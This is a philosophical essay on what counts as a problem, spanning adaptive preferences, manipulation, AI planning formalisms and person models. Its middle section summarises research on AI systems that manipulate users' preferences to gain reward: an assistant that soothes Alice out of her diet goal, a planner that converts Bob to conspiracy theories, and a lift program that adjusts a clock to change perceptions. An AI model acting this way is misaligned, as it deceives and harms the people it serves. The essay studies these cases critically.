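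But whether something benefits a person is a separate question from whether it solves their problem. If the stranger has recovered and Parfit still worries, he has a phantom problem, and a letter with the news would remove it. If the stranger had died, a forged letter reporting a recovery would comfort Parfit equally well but do nothing about what he wanted. Someone who couldn't cure the disease might forge the letter out of kindness, but it would not be a solution.

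### Sour grapes and second thoughts

A desire can't be false, so comparing it with the facts won't show whether a change in it was legitimate. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour and stops wanting them. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fox as his model for *adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, people do this unconsciously to escape the pain of wanting something they can't reach.

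Elster objected to the view that only satisfying desires matters, which implies that the fox loses nothing when somebody fences off the vine. He argued that the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them, so the fox's indifference can't justify keeping them from him. Similarly, a landlord can't defend damp walls by pointing out that his tenants have stopped asking for dry ones.

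The fable of the fox and the grapes doesn't separate a change in belief from a change in desire. Anyone could correct the fox's belief that the grapes are sour by giving him a sweet one, but that would make no difference if he no longer wanted grapes at all.

People can also change their desires on purpose, which philosophers call *character planning*. A Stoic who trains himself to want whatever happens knows what he is doing and why. Bovens (1992) argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that character planning, unlike sour grapes, leaves a person with coherent preferences. The incoherence of sour grapes is easy to see if the fox still likes every other sweet fruit and objects to these grapes only because they hang too high.

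Revising a desire for a reason is different from dropping it because it can't be satisfied. Suppose a student fails to get into a conservatoire. She might decide the next morning that concert pianists are all vain. Or she might spend a year accompanying singers and find that she prefers playing with other people to playing alone. Either way she stops wanting what she couldn't have, but the year with the singers would give her a reason that would still hold if the conservatoire offered her a place.

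Elster's account doesn't cover the man who grew up in damp rooms. He never wanted a dry flat, so he had no desire to reject, revise or train away. Yet his low expectations of housing surely come from the housing he has had.

### Truth, reasons, consent and endorsement

Persuasion and manipulation both change what people want, and there are four obvious candidates for what separates them.

One test is that a persuader should not leave people with false beliefs. This rules out a lying advertiser, but not a manipulation Parfit describes that involves no lies. Someone tells a man all about an addictive drug and then injects him with it against his wishes. From then on, he wakes each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and he always has a supply. He has no false beliefs, and his satisfied desires add up to a larger total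 than before, but hardly anyone would say that he had gained anything.

The drug does fail a stricter test, that people should change their desires only for *reasons* they can weigh. But people acquire many good desires without reasons. A child whose parents make her practise the violin every day may come to love it, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) traces the idea of educating desires through habit back to Aristotle. Adults change in this way too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a well-informed person's values can drift or transform, and that the new values need not be more rational than the old ones. A manipulator can also pass the test, since a salesman can give only sound reasons for buying and leave out the reasons against.

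Requiring *consent* would have protected the man from the injection. But people consent based on the desires they already have. A gambler may sign up for a casino's daily messages because he already wants to play too much, even though he knows the casino writes them to make him want to play more. Requiring consent would also rule out much ordinary conversation, since nobody gives permission before a friend talks them out of a bad idea.

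Parfit's answer to the drug case is close to the last criterion, *endorsement on reflection*. He would ignore the morning cravings and ask what the man prefers for his life as a whole. The man doesn't want to be an addict, either before the injection or after it. Parfit also considers a simpler rule of ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. He rejects it because someone in great pain would prefer not to have the desire for the pain to stop, and that desire clearly counts.

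Endorsement is an unreliable test because a thorough enough change also makes the person approve of it. Suppose a lonely man joins a sect that teaches him to regard doubt as a sin. When he reflects on his life, he reasons the way the sect taught him to, and he is glad he joined.

### Which self decides

The addict is an easy case because his earlier and later selves agree. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which they disagree. Alice has health problems, so she asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and approves of the assistant's influence,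 though this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

If the later Alice decides whether the change counts as a solution, the assistant can secure her approval by changing her. Leaving the decision to the earlier Alice prevents this, but it also rules out changes that come from her learning better. Carroll and colleagues mention a therapy chatbot that might encourage a patient's unhealthy thinking because it serves only his original wishes.

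Later approval can also give contradictory answers even when nobody has manipulated anyone. In Parfit's example, he could spend an evening at a party or at home reading *King Lear*, and he would never regret either choice. If his later approval settled the matter, each evening would be better than the other. He suggests also asking how glad he would have been with the other choice, and comparing the strength of the two preferences.

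Bykvist argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that how good a life is for someone depends only on how they feel about it while they are living it. By that rule, what Alice would have thought if she had stuck to her diet doesn't count against her contentment. *Hidden Desires* (2022) describes an opposing intuition that it is more prudent to satisfy the desires one has now than to replace them with new ones and satisfy those.

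### A model in which the system can change the reward

Carroll and colleagues put this question into mathematical form. They start from a standard model in which a system acts in steps. At each step, the system takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a reward function scores the result. The best *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total reward.

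In the standard model, the reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues make it depend on the person's *cognitive state*, *m*, which includes the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person judges the system's actions. An action can now change *m* as well as the world. If the state of the world stays the same, *R*(*m*, *a*) is the score that a person in cognitive state *m* gives to action *a*. The same person can score the same action differently at different times, so someone has to decide which scores to use.

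One of their examples is Bob, whose system can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows him conspiracy theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. The scores are

*R*(natural, leave alone) = 10 and *R*(natural, show) = −100,

*R*(converted, leave alone) = −100 and *R*(converted, show) = 100.

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and scores each action by the preferences he has at the time. Over *H* steps, leaving him alone gets a total of 10*H*. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step gets −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100*H* − 200. The second total is larger when *H* is 3 or more, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

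The best policy changes with the version of Bob who does the scoring. These are the totals for three steps.

| Who scores the actions | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 | convert him |
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 | leave him alone |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 | convert him |

Using Bob's initial scores works here only because he starts out sensible. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same standard would require the system to keep him one. This standard can also make people miserable. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps pushing after he comes to hate it.

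The argument that Bob gains more than he loses, if the scores he gives at each step are right, assumes that the scores of two different Bobs are comparable. The natural Bob could reply that his objection is really worth −10,000, and the converted Bob could then raise his own score to match, with no obvious place to stop.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each one either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious. Planning only one step ahead prevents some manipulation, but it also leads a recommender system to serve clickbait, which users click on now and trust less later. Using the preferences people would have developed without the system still pushes the poet into poetry. Treating one version of the person as the authority works if it is the right version, but the standards were supposed to help decide which version that is. Banning all influence on preferences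 makes doing nothing the best policy in most of their examples.

Their own cautious proposal, ParetoUD, permits a policy only if every version of the person that could come about would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. It then selects a permitted policy that no other permitted policy improves on for one version without being worse for another. For Bob, this leaves only doing nothing, because his natural self objects to any conspiracy theories.

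That seems right for Bob. But Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the sofa. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but she favours it once she has energy. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her, though one could also say it should respect her wish to be left in peace. ParetoUD forbids the nudge, and any standard that uses only the numbers must treat her the same as Bob.

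These toy examples use invented numbers, so they show that each standard can fail but not how often. The numbers also leave out how the person changed. Bob may have changed because he believed something false, whereas Diana only had to get moving. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the two cases, but doubt that anyone could include everything relevant in practice.

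### Replies since 2024

*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) considers preferences that change across a whole group. It likens Carroll and colleagues' model to *reward machines*, which can make a reward depend on the order of events, for example by rewarding dessert only if it comes after the main course. Such a reward could in principle depend on how a person came to want something, but someone would still have to decide which ways of coming to want it were acceptable.

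Kanwal and Tran try to decide some of this. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and they regard influence on people's preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints:

- It should not create too much conflict among the person's own desires, goals and values.
- The person should not, at the end, have much reason to wish things had gone differently.
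- There should be a limit on how far and how fast the system shifts the person's preferences, compared with a baseline. For a teaching system, the baseline might be a human tutor.
- It should not add to the factual errors in beliefs that shape what the person wants.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep the person's options open.

If the conspiracy theories are false, the constraint on factual errors can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the numbers alone could not do. The constraint on regret is weaker because it relies on the person's judgement after the change, and the converted Bob is happy with how things went. A slow change that involves no factual error, such as a growing taste for gambling, might satisfy every constraint unless the limit on total change were tight. Kanwal and Tran leave the limits and the baseline as open questions that depend partly on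 value judgements.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, has coding rules for deciding whether a chatbot has distorted someone's values. Under these rules, a change in a user's moral view counts as learning, not distortion, if the user reflects on what the chatbot said, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view is authentically their own. This test depends on both the user's reasons and their endorsement of the new view, and it sensibly leaves people free to change their minds.

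People can sincerely call a view their own after forgetting where it came from, so feeling that a view is authentic doesn't show that it is. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which shifts in moral judgement lasted 14 days, and suggests that users may be unaware of a chatbot's influence.

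## A problem as a start state and a goal: the definition used in artificial intelligence

In artificial intelligence, a problem is usually defined by just a start state, a way to recognise the goal and a list of possible actions. This definition requires no knowledge about the person involved, while judging whether a chatbot has helped or manipulated someone requires a good deal.

### The General Problem Solver

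In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, or GPS. The program took a start state and a goal, and looked for a sequence of steps from one to the other. Many ideas for its method came from transcripts of people thinking aloud, the technique Duncker had used.

Newell and Simon (1976) later wrote that to state a problem is to specify a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. They offered this as an answer to the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* of how anyone can look for what they don't know, or recognise it when they find it. A chess player, for example, can recognise checkmate without knowing how to force it. The player has the test but no generator that produces a winning move directly, so has to try out moves and judge them.

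Researchers who write planning programs use a more detailed version:

*P* = (Σ, *s*₀, *G*), where Σ = (*S*, *A*, *T*).

Here *s*₀ is the start state and *G* is the set of states that pass the goal test. Σ describes how the world works. It contains the possible states *S*, the possible actions *A*, and a rule *T* that gives the next state, *T*(*s*, *a*), when someone takes action *a* in state *s*. A solution is a *plan*, a sequence of actions that leads from *s*₀ to a state in *G*.

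*Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* (2024) uses this definition to describe the classic puzzle of measuring an exact amount of water with two unmarked jugs. The state is the volume in each jug, and the actions are filling a jug, emptying it and pouring it into the other. The puzzle is solved when the target jug holds the right amount. A rule against undoing the previous action shortens the search, but it wouldn't matter to someone who wanted the water.

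*G* corresponds to the desired state *d*. The start state *s*₀ represents both the actual state *w* and the perceived state *p*, because classical planning assumes that the description of the start is correct. Nothing corresponds to the threshold *θ*, so the formalism treats a goal that nobody would make any effort to reach like any other.

### Three blocks

GPS used a method called *means-ends analysis*. It compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked up an action that removes that kind of difference. If something prevented the action, removing that obstacle became a smaller goal, and the program applied the same method to it.

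Futility Closet's *The Sussman Anomaly* (2024) describes an example by the MIT computer scientist Gerald Sussman of how a planning program can go wrong. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and the program can move only one block at a time.

The start differs from the goal in two ways, since A is not on B and B is not on C. Suppose the program begins with the first difference. It can't move A while C is on top, so it puts C on the table and then puts A on B. To get B onto C, it must then take A back off B. If the program begins with the second difference instead, it can put B on C at once, but this buries A under two blocks.

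The shortest plan has three moves.

| Move | Is A on B? | Is B on C? | Differences left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | no | no | 2 |
| Put C on the table | no | no | 2 |
| Put B on C | no | yes | 1 |
| Put A on B | yes | yes | 0 |

The first of these moves removes neither difference, while the tempting move of putting B on C straight away removes one. The number of differences is therefore only a rough guide to which move to make. This hardly matters with three blocks, because they have only 13 possible arrangements and a computer can try them all. Ten blocks have nearly 59 million, so a program needs some guide to what to try first.

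The number of differences resembles the gap *g*, but it estimates how far the search still has to go, which may have little to do with how much anyone minds the gap. If a roof is missing one tile, the planner counts only one difference from the goal, but the person sleeping under the hole may mind it a lot.

### A reward instead of a goal test

Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, keeps the states, the actions and the rule for what happens next, though the system may have to discover the rule by trying actions. It replaces the goal test with a reward function, *R*(*s*, *a*), and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

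A designer can put the block task in this form by giving a reward of −1 for every move until the tower is standing. The shortest plan then earns −3. The plan that starts by putting A on B, and has to take it off again, needs five moves and earns −5. The best policy therefore follows the shortest plan, so the task is still to find that plan.

A reward can also express trade-offs that a yes-or-no test can't. If block A chips easily, the designer can subtract more for each move that involves it, and the system will weigh the damage against the extra moves needed to avoid it. But the reward contains no more information than the goal test about why anyone wants a tower.

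### Cox's criticism

In *The Problem with Problems*, the computer scientist Michael Cox (2019) argues that this omission is serious. He thinks the usual formalism describes puzzles, which carry no threat or risk for the agent (the person or program that acts). A planner with the goal of putting A on B will do it, but it has no information about what was wrong with A being on the table. The reason "remains in the head of the researcher". As a result, the planner can't explain why reaching the goal solves anything, and a person has to supply every new problem.

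Cox contrasts this with a second task that looks much the same. Blocks A, B and C form a house, and a triangular block D is its roof. The planner has to put D on A to keep the water out when it rains. Cox says that water in someone's living space is a problem and a random arrangement of blocks is not. Yet both tasks have the same form when a researcher writes them as a start state and a goal, and a planner can solve either without being given the reason for the goal.

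Knowing the reason for a goal is useful when something changes. For example, if block D was meant to keep rain off a house and it breaks, a planner whose goal is "D on A" fails. A system that also represented the rain could look for something else to cover the house.

A reward doesn't remove the difficulty. Cox (2020), in a longer paper also called *The Problem with Problems*, accepts that the start state may have lower utility (a number for how good a state is) than the goal, but argues that this still leaves the problem implicit, where the system can't inspect it.

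Cox defines a problem as a situation that limits an agent's choice of goals or actions. If neighbours let their lawns grow wild and abandon cars in the street, a homeowner has a problem because her house loses value, even if she doesn't want to sell it. Under the working definition of a problem as a gap, she has one only if she would give something up to be rid of the cars. Cox's definition therefore covers some trouble that people haven't noticed yet. But nearly everything that happens closes off some future choice, so without his condition that the risk be "significant", almost anything would count as a problem.

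### The six parts of Cox's alternative

Cox proposes representing a problem with six parts instead of three. The longer paper tries them out in a simulated harbour, where an underwater vehicle has orders to clear mines from two areas. On its way to the first area, the vehicle detects an unexpected mine with its sonar. The mine lies outside the shipping lane, so the vehicle adds only the goal of avoiding it. Between the two areas, it detects another unexpected mine, this time inside the lane. The table gives the six parts for this second mine.

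| Part | What it contains | The mine in the shipping lane |
|---|---|---|
| Observed state | what the agent perceives now | a mine ahead |
| Expected state | what the agent's model predicted | clear water |
| Background knowledge | how actions change the world, and how to form goals and plans | how to travel, avoid mines and clear them |
| History | the goals, plans and actions so far, including changes to them | the first area is clear, and the vehicle is on its way to the second |
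| Explanation | a chain of causes from the observed state to a loss of choice | an enemy vessel may have laid the mine, which endangers ships in the lane |
| New goal | a state that would solve the problem | the vehicle has cleared the mine |

The vehicle expected neither mine, but only the second endangers shipping. The vehicle detects something unusual by comparing what it observes with the state it expected, then uses an explanation to determine whether the difference matters. An unexpected windfall would therefore not count as a problem.

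Cox wants agents to work out the last two parts for themselves. A classical planner takes a goal and returns a plan. The agent he proposes would take the first four parts and return an explanation, a new goal and a plan. He doesn't claim to have built it, and he reports that separating true problems from minor surprises is quite difficult.

### What the missing reason buys

Leaving out the reason makes it easier to write programs that solve many kinds of problems. If building a roof and playing with blocks have the same form, one program can solve both, and an improvement to its search helps with both. Newell and Simon describe GPS as perhaps the first of a series of programs meant to separate general methods of problem solving from the requirements of particular tasks. Puzzles are convenient for studying such methods. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, quoted in the University of Washington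 lecture slides *Problem Formulation* (2017), thinks puzzles and games explain things well because they are both rich and simple.

Part of Cox's complaint also disappears if the researcher writes a better goal. "D on A" is a means to a dry house, much as the faster report was a means to an earlier decision for the plant buyer. With the goal "no water gets in", an ordinary planner could use a tarpaulin when the roof breaks. Cox could ask why the water matters. He says it would damage the agent's possessions, which would lose value and leave the agent with less choice. His explanation stops there, so his agent also relies on a standard that somebody gave it.

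This is a good defence of the formalism as a description of what a solver has to search, but not as a definition of a problem. The formalism applies equally to a leaking house and to a random arrangement of blocks, which isn't a problem because nobody wants the blocks moved. But Cox seems wrong to exclude puzzles. Someone who spends a weekend on a chess puzzle wants to solve it, and so has a problem, just as a mathematician working on P versus NP does, though nothing threatens her.

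### Whose choices the agent protects

In Cox's roof example, the agent is building a house for itself and its possessions. Suppose instead that a robot is building the house for a family. If the roof leaks, the rain ruins the family's furniture, but the robot can still do everything it could do before. By Cox's definition, the leak is a problem for the family but not for the robot. The robot explains problems by how they reduce its own choices, so its explanation gives it no reason to mend the roof.

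The mine-clearing vehicle is a partial exception, because danger to the ships in the lane leads it to form a new goal even though the ships are not part of the vehicle. The definition also allows a problem to belong to several agents. But the vehicle protects the ships because its designers treated mines in the lane as a hazard to shipping. Nothing in the six parts represents what the ships' captains know or want. If the captains had already heard about the mine and chosen another route, the vehicle would need another source of information to find out.

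*Goal Operations for Cognitive Systems*, an earlier paper by Cox and two colleagues, lists things an agent can do with a goal, such as forming it, changing it or checking that it is still useful. The only one that involves another agent is handing it a goal. A model of the person with the problem would be a further addition to Cox's scheme.

People who build AI systems can also leave the person out. In *AI for the Common Good?!*, Berendt (2018) urges researchers to ask what the problem is and who defines it. After an exploratory survey of 99 contributions to conferences on AI and data science for social good, she concluded that researchers don't ask such questions enough.

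### Problems in their settings

Cox wants to add to the formal description of a problem. *Problem Solving and Situated Cognition* (Kirsh, 2008) presents a more basic objection, that a problem has no structure independent of its setting. The objection comes from situated cognition, which studies thinking together with the tools, customs and surroundings people use when they think. On this view, what counts as a problem varies from one activity to another, and psychologists have no single thing called "problem solving" to explain.

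One of his cases comes from a study of Brazilian children who sold goods in street markets. A girl had to give the price of ten coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. At school she had learned to multiply by ten by putting a zero on the end, but she started with the price of three coconuts, 105, because she often sold them in threes. She added 210 for six more and 35 for the last one, and got 350. Children like her did less well on the same sums at school, where they used the methods taught there.

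In another study, the anthropologist Jean Lave watched people shop in supermarkets. They rarely checked the unit prices on the labels. Someone choosing between a five-ounce packet at $3.29 and a six-ounce packet at $3.59 might ask whether one more ounce was worth 30 cents. Shoppers also thought about where they would store the food, how soon they would use it and what their families thought of the brand.

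The price of ten coconuts is 350 cruzeiros by either method, so the girl had the same problem as a pupil in a classroom and solved it differently. In Newell and Simon's terms, she changed the generator and kept the test. The shoppers, however, had a different test, so a researcher who marked them down for missing the lowest unit price would be judging them by a goal they didn't have.

Kirsh also uses the game of fifteen, in which players take turns picking numbered tiles, and the first to hold three that add up to fifteen wins. Each move corresponds to a move in noughts and crosses. Yet people play fifteen more slowly and make more mistakes, and skill at one game rarely carries over to the other. This is good evidence that an abstract description can't by itself explain how people solve a problem. The two games still share a structure, however, since a winning move in one is a winning move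 in the other.

Other psychologists have found the abstract approach more useful. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, holds that means-ends analysis can describe human thinking in general, although it needs an addition to explain how people improve with practice. Kirsh himself says that situated cognition has no theory of problem solving to compete with the classical one.

His strongest point is that the classical theory leaves out what happens before the search begins. He imagines someone trying to find a shop in a shopping centre, using a map that doesn't mark where they are. Most people can easily trace a route on the map. It is harder to work out where they are standing and then match the route to the corridors around them. The theory explains the search for a route but takes for granted the map and the person's place on it.

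In Brontosaurus Tower, likewise, a planner will never find the mirrors if an engineer has listed only changes to the machinery as possible actions.

Programs can now do some of this earlier work. In *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, language models write the states, actions and constraints that a researcher once had to write by hand. A language model may well have learned the story of the mirrors and include them among the actions. But to write the goal test for the tower, it would need information about whether it was working for the landlord or for a tenant who is late for a meeting.

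## Whether a system can grasp a problem without a model of the person who has it

A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when the room cools to 19. Hardly anyone would say it has a notion of what a problem is, although comparing a reading with a setting looks a little like comparing a perceived state with a desired one. A planner that counts the blocks still out of place makes much the same comparison, with more items to check. The question is whether what both lack is a model of a person.

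### A thermostat, a hungry dog and a neighbour

"Having a notion of a problem" could refer to any of three abilities. The first is *registering a discrepancy*, which takes only two quantities and a way to compare them. The second is *having an unmet goal of one's own*, as a hungry dog does. The third is *recognising that someone else has a problem*, as the neighbour does when she opens her door at midnight, finds the woman from the next flat in her coat, and gathers that the woman thinks there is gas in her bedroom.

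A thermostat can detect that a room is cold without a model of a person, and a dog can be hungry without one. Cox's mine-clearing vehicle, which explains problems by how they limit an agent's choices, doesn't need one either. So such a model could be essential only for recognising someone else's problem.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that living things set their own goals because they build and maintain themselves. A bacterium that swims towards food is keeping itself alive without being told to. An algorithm's goals, in his view, always come from outside, for example from a programmer. If he is right, no program has problems of its own, but a program might still recognise other people's, since recognising a problem doesn't require having it. Jaeger would probably reject that too, because he holds that the symbols in a program have no meaning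 outside it, so a variable labelled "what the tenant wants" would not be about the tenant. We can ask what a system would need in order to recognise a problem without settling this dispute.

### The argument for a person model

The argument has four steps.

1. To have the notion of someone else's problem is to be able to tell problems from non-problems, in unusual cases as well as common ones.
2. Whether a person has a problem depends on what they perceive and want, and either can change while everything around them stays the same.
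3. A system with the notion must therefore keep track of what the person perceives and wants separately from how things are.
4. Keeping track of these separately is having a person model.

If all four are true, a system without a person model has no notion of anyone else's problems.

A system can't always tell whether someone has a problem from her surroundings alone. Suppose it judges whether a woman in a flat has a problem only by the state of the air. The air is equally clean on two nights, so the system gives the same verdict for both. But on one night a chirping alarm has frightened her out of the flat, and on the other she is asleep. One verdict must be wrong, and a better air sensor wouldn't correct it because the air is the same on both nights.

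A rule that took in everything, including the state of her brain, could get both nights right, because her beliefs are part of the world too. But it would have to work out from that state what she believes about the air and what she wants, which is the tracking the argument requires. "Separately" means that the machine's record of either her beliefs or the air can change while its record of the other stays the same, which doesn't require two compartments.

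### Chocolate and broccoli

Psychologists have a well-known test of whether children can model another person's beliefs. In *Beliefs about Beliefs*, Wimmer and Perner (1983) told children about a boy called Maxi, who puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green one. The children then had to show where Maxi would look for it when he came back. None of the three- to four-year-olds consistently pointed to the blue cupboard, but 57 percent of those aged four to six did, and 86 percent of those aged six to nine.

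A child who points to the green cupboard because the chocolate is there is applying a rule like *v*(*w*). Maxi has a problem that he doesn't notice until he opens the blue cupboard.

A child who uses the rule that people look for a thing where they last saw it already has a simple record of what Maxi believes. The rule mentions only cupboards and past events, so a child might seem able to use it without thinking about beliefs. But to apply it, the child has to remember where Maxi last saw the chocolate as well as where it is now, and use the first to predict what Maxi does. The rule would fail if somebody told Maxi about the move, and a child who could allow for that would have a better record of what he believes.

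The chocolate story tests only the perception half of a person model, since everyone assumes that Maxi wants the chocolate. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) tested the desire half in *Early Reasoning about Desires*. An experimenter tasted raw broccoli and crackers in front of a small child, acted delighted by the broccoli and disgusted by the crackers, and then held out her hand for some food. At 14 months, children mostly gave her crackers, which they preferred themselves, but at 18 months they gave her broccoli. So children seem to allow for other people's tastes well before they can answer questions about other people's mistakes, and a system could also have one half of a person model without the other.

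### Whether the usual cases are enough

A practical person might say that the first step of the argument requires too much by requiring success in unusual cases. People are usually right about whether their air is safe. If the woman is right on 98 nights out of 100, a rule based on the air alone is also right on 98.

A system can do many jobs well enough without a model of the person it serves. A ventilation system, for example, can open a vent without any information about what the people in the room believe. But getting the right result doesn't show that a system grasps the problem. If two out of 100 insurance claims are fraudulent, a clerk who approves every claim is right 98 times, yet we wouldn't say he can recognise fraud.

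A solver can also make the unusual cases common. While a program controls only the lifts, the tenants' impression of the wait rises and falls with the actual wait. If the program can also set the lobby clock, it can change one without the other whenever that helps it meet its goal. A rule that worked only because the two normally move together then stops working.

The objection does show that the first step shouldn't demand perfection. People often misread one another, and a four-year-old who gets the chocolate story wrong can still see that a crying friend needs help. A notion of a problem can be partial, so it seems fair to ask only that a system's mistakes don't come from leaving out perception and desire altogether.

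### Facts and needs

Some trouble doesn't depend on what anyone perceives. A newborn short of vitamin K is in danger whatever its parents think, and so is a woman asleep in a flat where the boiler is leaking gas. A blood test detects the deficiency and an alarm detects the gas, though neither has a model of the person in danger.

The alarm relies on a desire that its designers took into account in advance. Nearly everyone wants to go on breathing, so the designers could set the danger level once, at the factory, for every buyer. They couldn't do the same for the temperature of a living room, because people prefer different temperatures, so thermostats have dials. Explaining the alarm this way is better than replying that the working definition excludes both cases, which seems to settle the argument by choosing the definition.

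A machine can do useful work without a model of the person when everyone wants the same thing and the difficulty is detecting a fact. But in that case, the notion of a problem belongs to the machine's designers.

### Asking instead of modelling

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at the floor in front of it doesn't need to store a map of the floor. By the same reasoning, the best model of a person might be the person herself, and a system could find out whether a tenant has a problem by asking her.

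Asking the person is often the right thing to do, because a tenant knows more about her own wishes than a program is likely to guess. But she can't report a leak she hasn't noticed, and a solver has to interpret whatever she does say, as with the plant buyer's request for a faster report. In Brontosaurus Tower, a system would also have to decide whether to ask the tenants or the landlord.

A system that records "she thinks the wait is six minutes and wants it to be one", and keeps this separate from its own measurement of four minutes, has a model of the person, which it filled in by asking questions rather than by inference. A system that only passes on her yes or no about whether something is a problem relies on *her* notion of a problem. It can give correct answers without grasping what a problem is, just as someone who phones a botanist about every tree can label the oaks correctly without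 being able to recognise one.

### Whether training could supply the model

A better reply to the argument accepts all four steps. Suppose the program that runs Brontosaurus Tower learns only from the number of letters tenants write. Whether they write depends on what they perceive, what they want and how much they will put up with. A program that predicts letters well in all sorts of weeks may therefore have to represent those things, even if no one builds in the idea that tenants have minds. Training on outcomes alone would then have produced a person model.

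This is an empirical guess, but it has some mathematics behind it. The oldest result of this kind is the *good regulator theorem*. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, imagine a system in some state *s*, to which a regulator makes a response *r*. Together these determine an outcome, *z* = *ψ*(*r*, *s*). They count regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, and measure the variation by the entropy

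*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

which is zero when the outcome is always the same. They prove that the simplest regulator to reach the minimum always makes the same response to the same state, so that *r* = *h*(*s*) for some mapping *h*.

To prove this, suppose the regulator sometimes sends one lift down to a lobby crowd of thirty and sometimes two. If the waits differ, the regulator wasn't optimal, because it could make waits less varied by favouring whichever of the two is already more common overall. If the waits are the same, it can drop one of the responses without changing the wait.

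In this theorem, "model" means only the mapping *h*, which can even be a rule that gives the same response to every state, such as always sending two lifts. John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of AI alignment, says in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematical paper. Conant and Ashby add that a needlessly complicated regulator can be just as successful without being a model.

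Their measure of success also leaves out what anyone wants. If every tenant waits exactly twenty minutes every day, the entropy of the waits is zero.

Their distinction between regulators that respond to errors and regulators that respond to causes is more useful for the tower. A cow can generate more heat after its blood has cooled, but normally its skin detects the cold air first, and it generates the heat before its blood cools at all. A regulator that responds only to errors can never remove all the variation, because something has to go wrong before it acts. A landlord who waits for letters has the same limitation. A program could do better by responding to whatever causes the letters, which is a reason for it to represent the causes. But the most useful cause may be the crowd in the lobby at nine o'clock, and a camera can count people without any information about what they want.

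Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) defend a different version of the idea in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They show that when an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment. This is consistent with the many artificial creatures that do their jobs with no apparent model inside them. But an observer could presumably interpret a thermostat this way too, so being interpretable in this way isn't enough to give a system a model of a person.

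### Agents that can achieve many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result much closer to what the reply needs. They show that, contrary to Brooks, an agent can't be generally capable without learning a model of the world, under certain assumptions. The world has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, the chances of moving between states don't change over time, and the agent can observe the state completely. The agent must also be competent at a wide range of goals. For every goal with up to *n* sub-goals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

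Let *q* be the true chance that an action in one state leads to some other state. An outsider can then work out an estimate *q̂* purely from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

|*q̂* − *q*| ≤ √( 2*q*(1 − *q*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

If an outcome has an even chance of happening and the agent always achieves at least 80 percent of the best possible success rate, the error is at most about 0.11 when *n* is 51 and about 0.011 when *n* is 5,001. So the more complex the goals an agent can handle, the more accurate the model its choices reveal.

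The method is to offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose a tenant becomes annoyed in 30 percent of two-minute waits, and we want to learn this figure from the program that runs the lifts. We give the program a goal it can meet either by pressing button A and then having her become annoyed at most *k* times in twenty such waits, or by pressing button B and having her become annoyed more than *k* times. A perfectly competent program presses the button for the more likely result. It presses B when *k* is 5 or less and A when *k* is 6 or more, so it switches at 6 out of 20, or 30 percent.

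Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the chances of each action's outcomes with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only has to get the next step right needs no such model.

The agent in the theorem has to be good at achieving many goals, including some that nobody would set, like annoying a tenant more than six times in twenty. If "annoyed" can be one of the states, it seems that a capable enough agent of this kind must have learned how tenants work. The program that runs the tower has only one goal, to keep the number of letters down, so the theorem may not apply to it. A general-purpose assistant trained on thousands of tasks is a better match.

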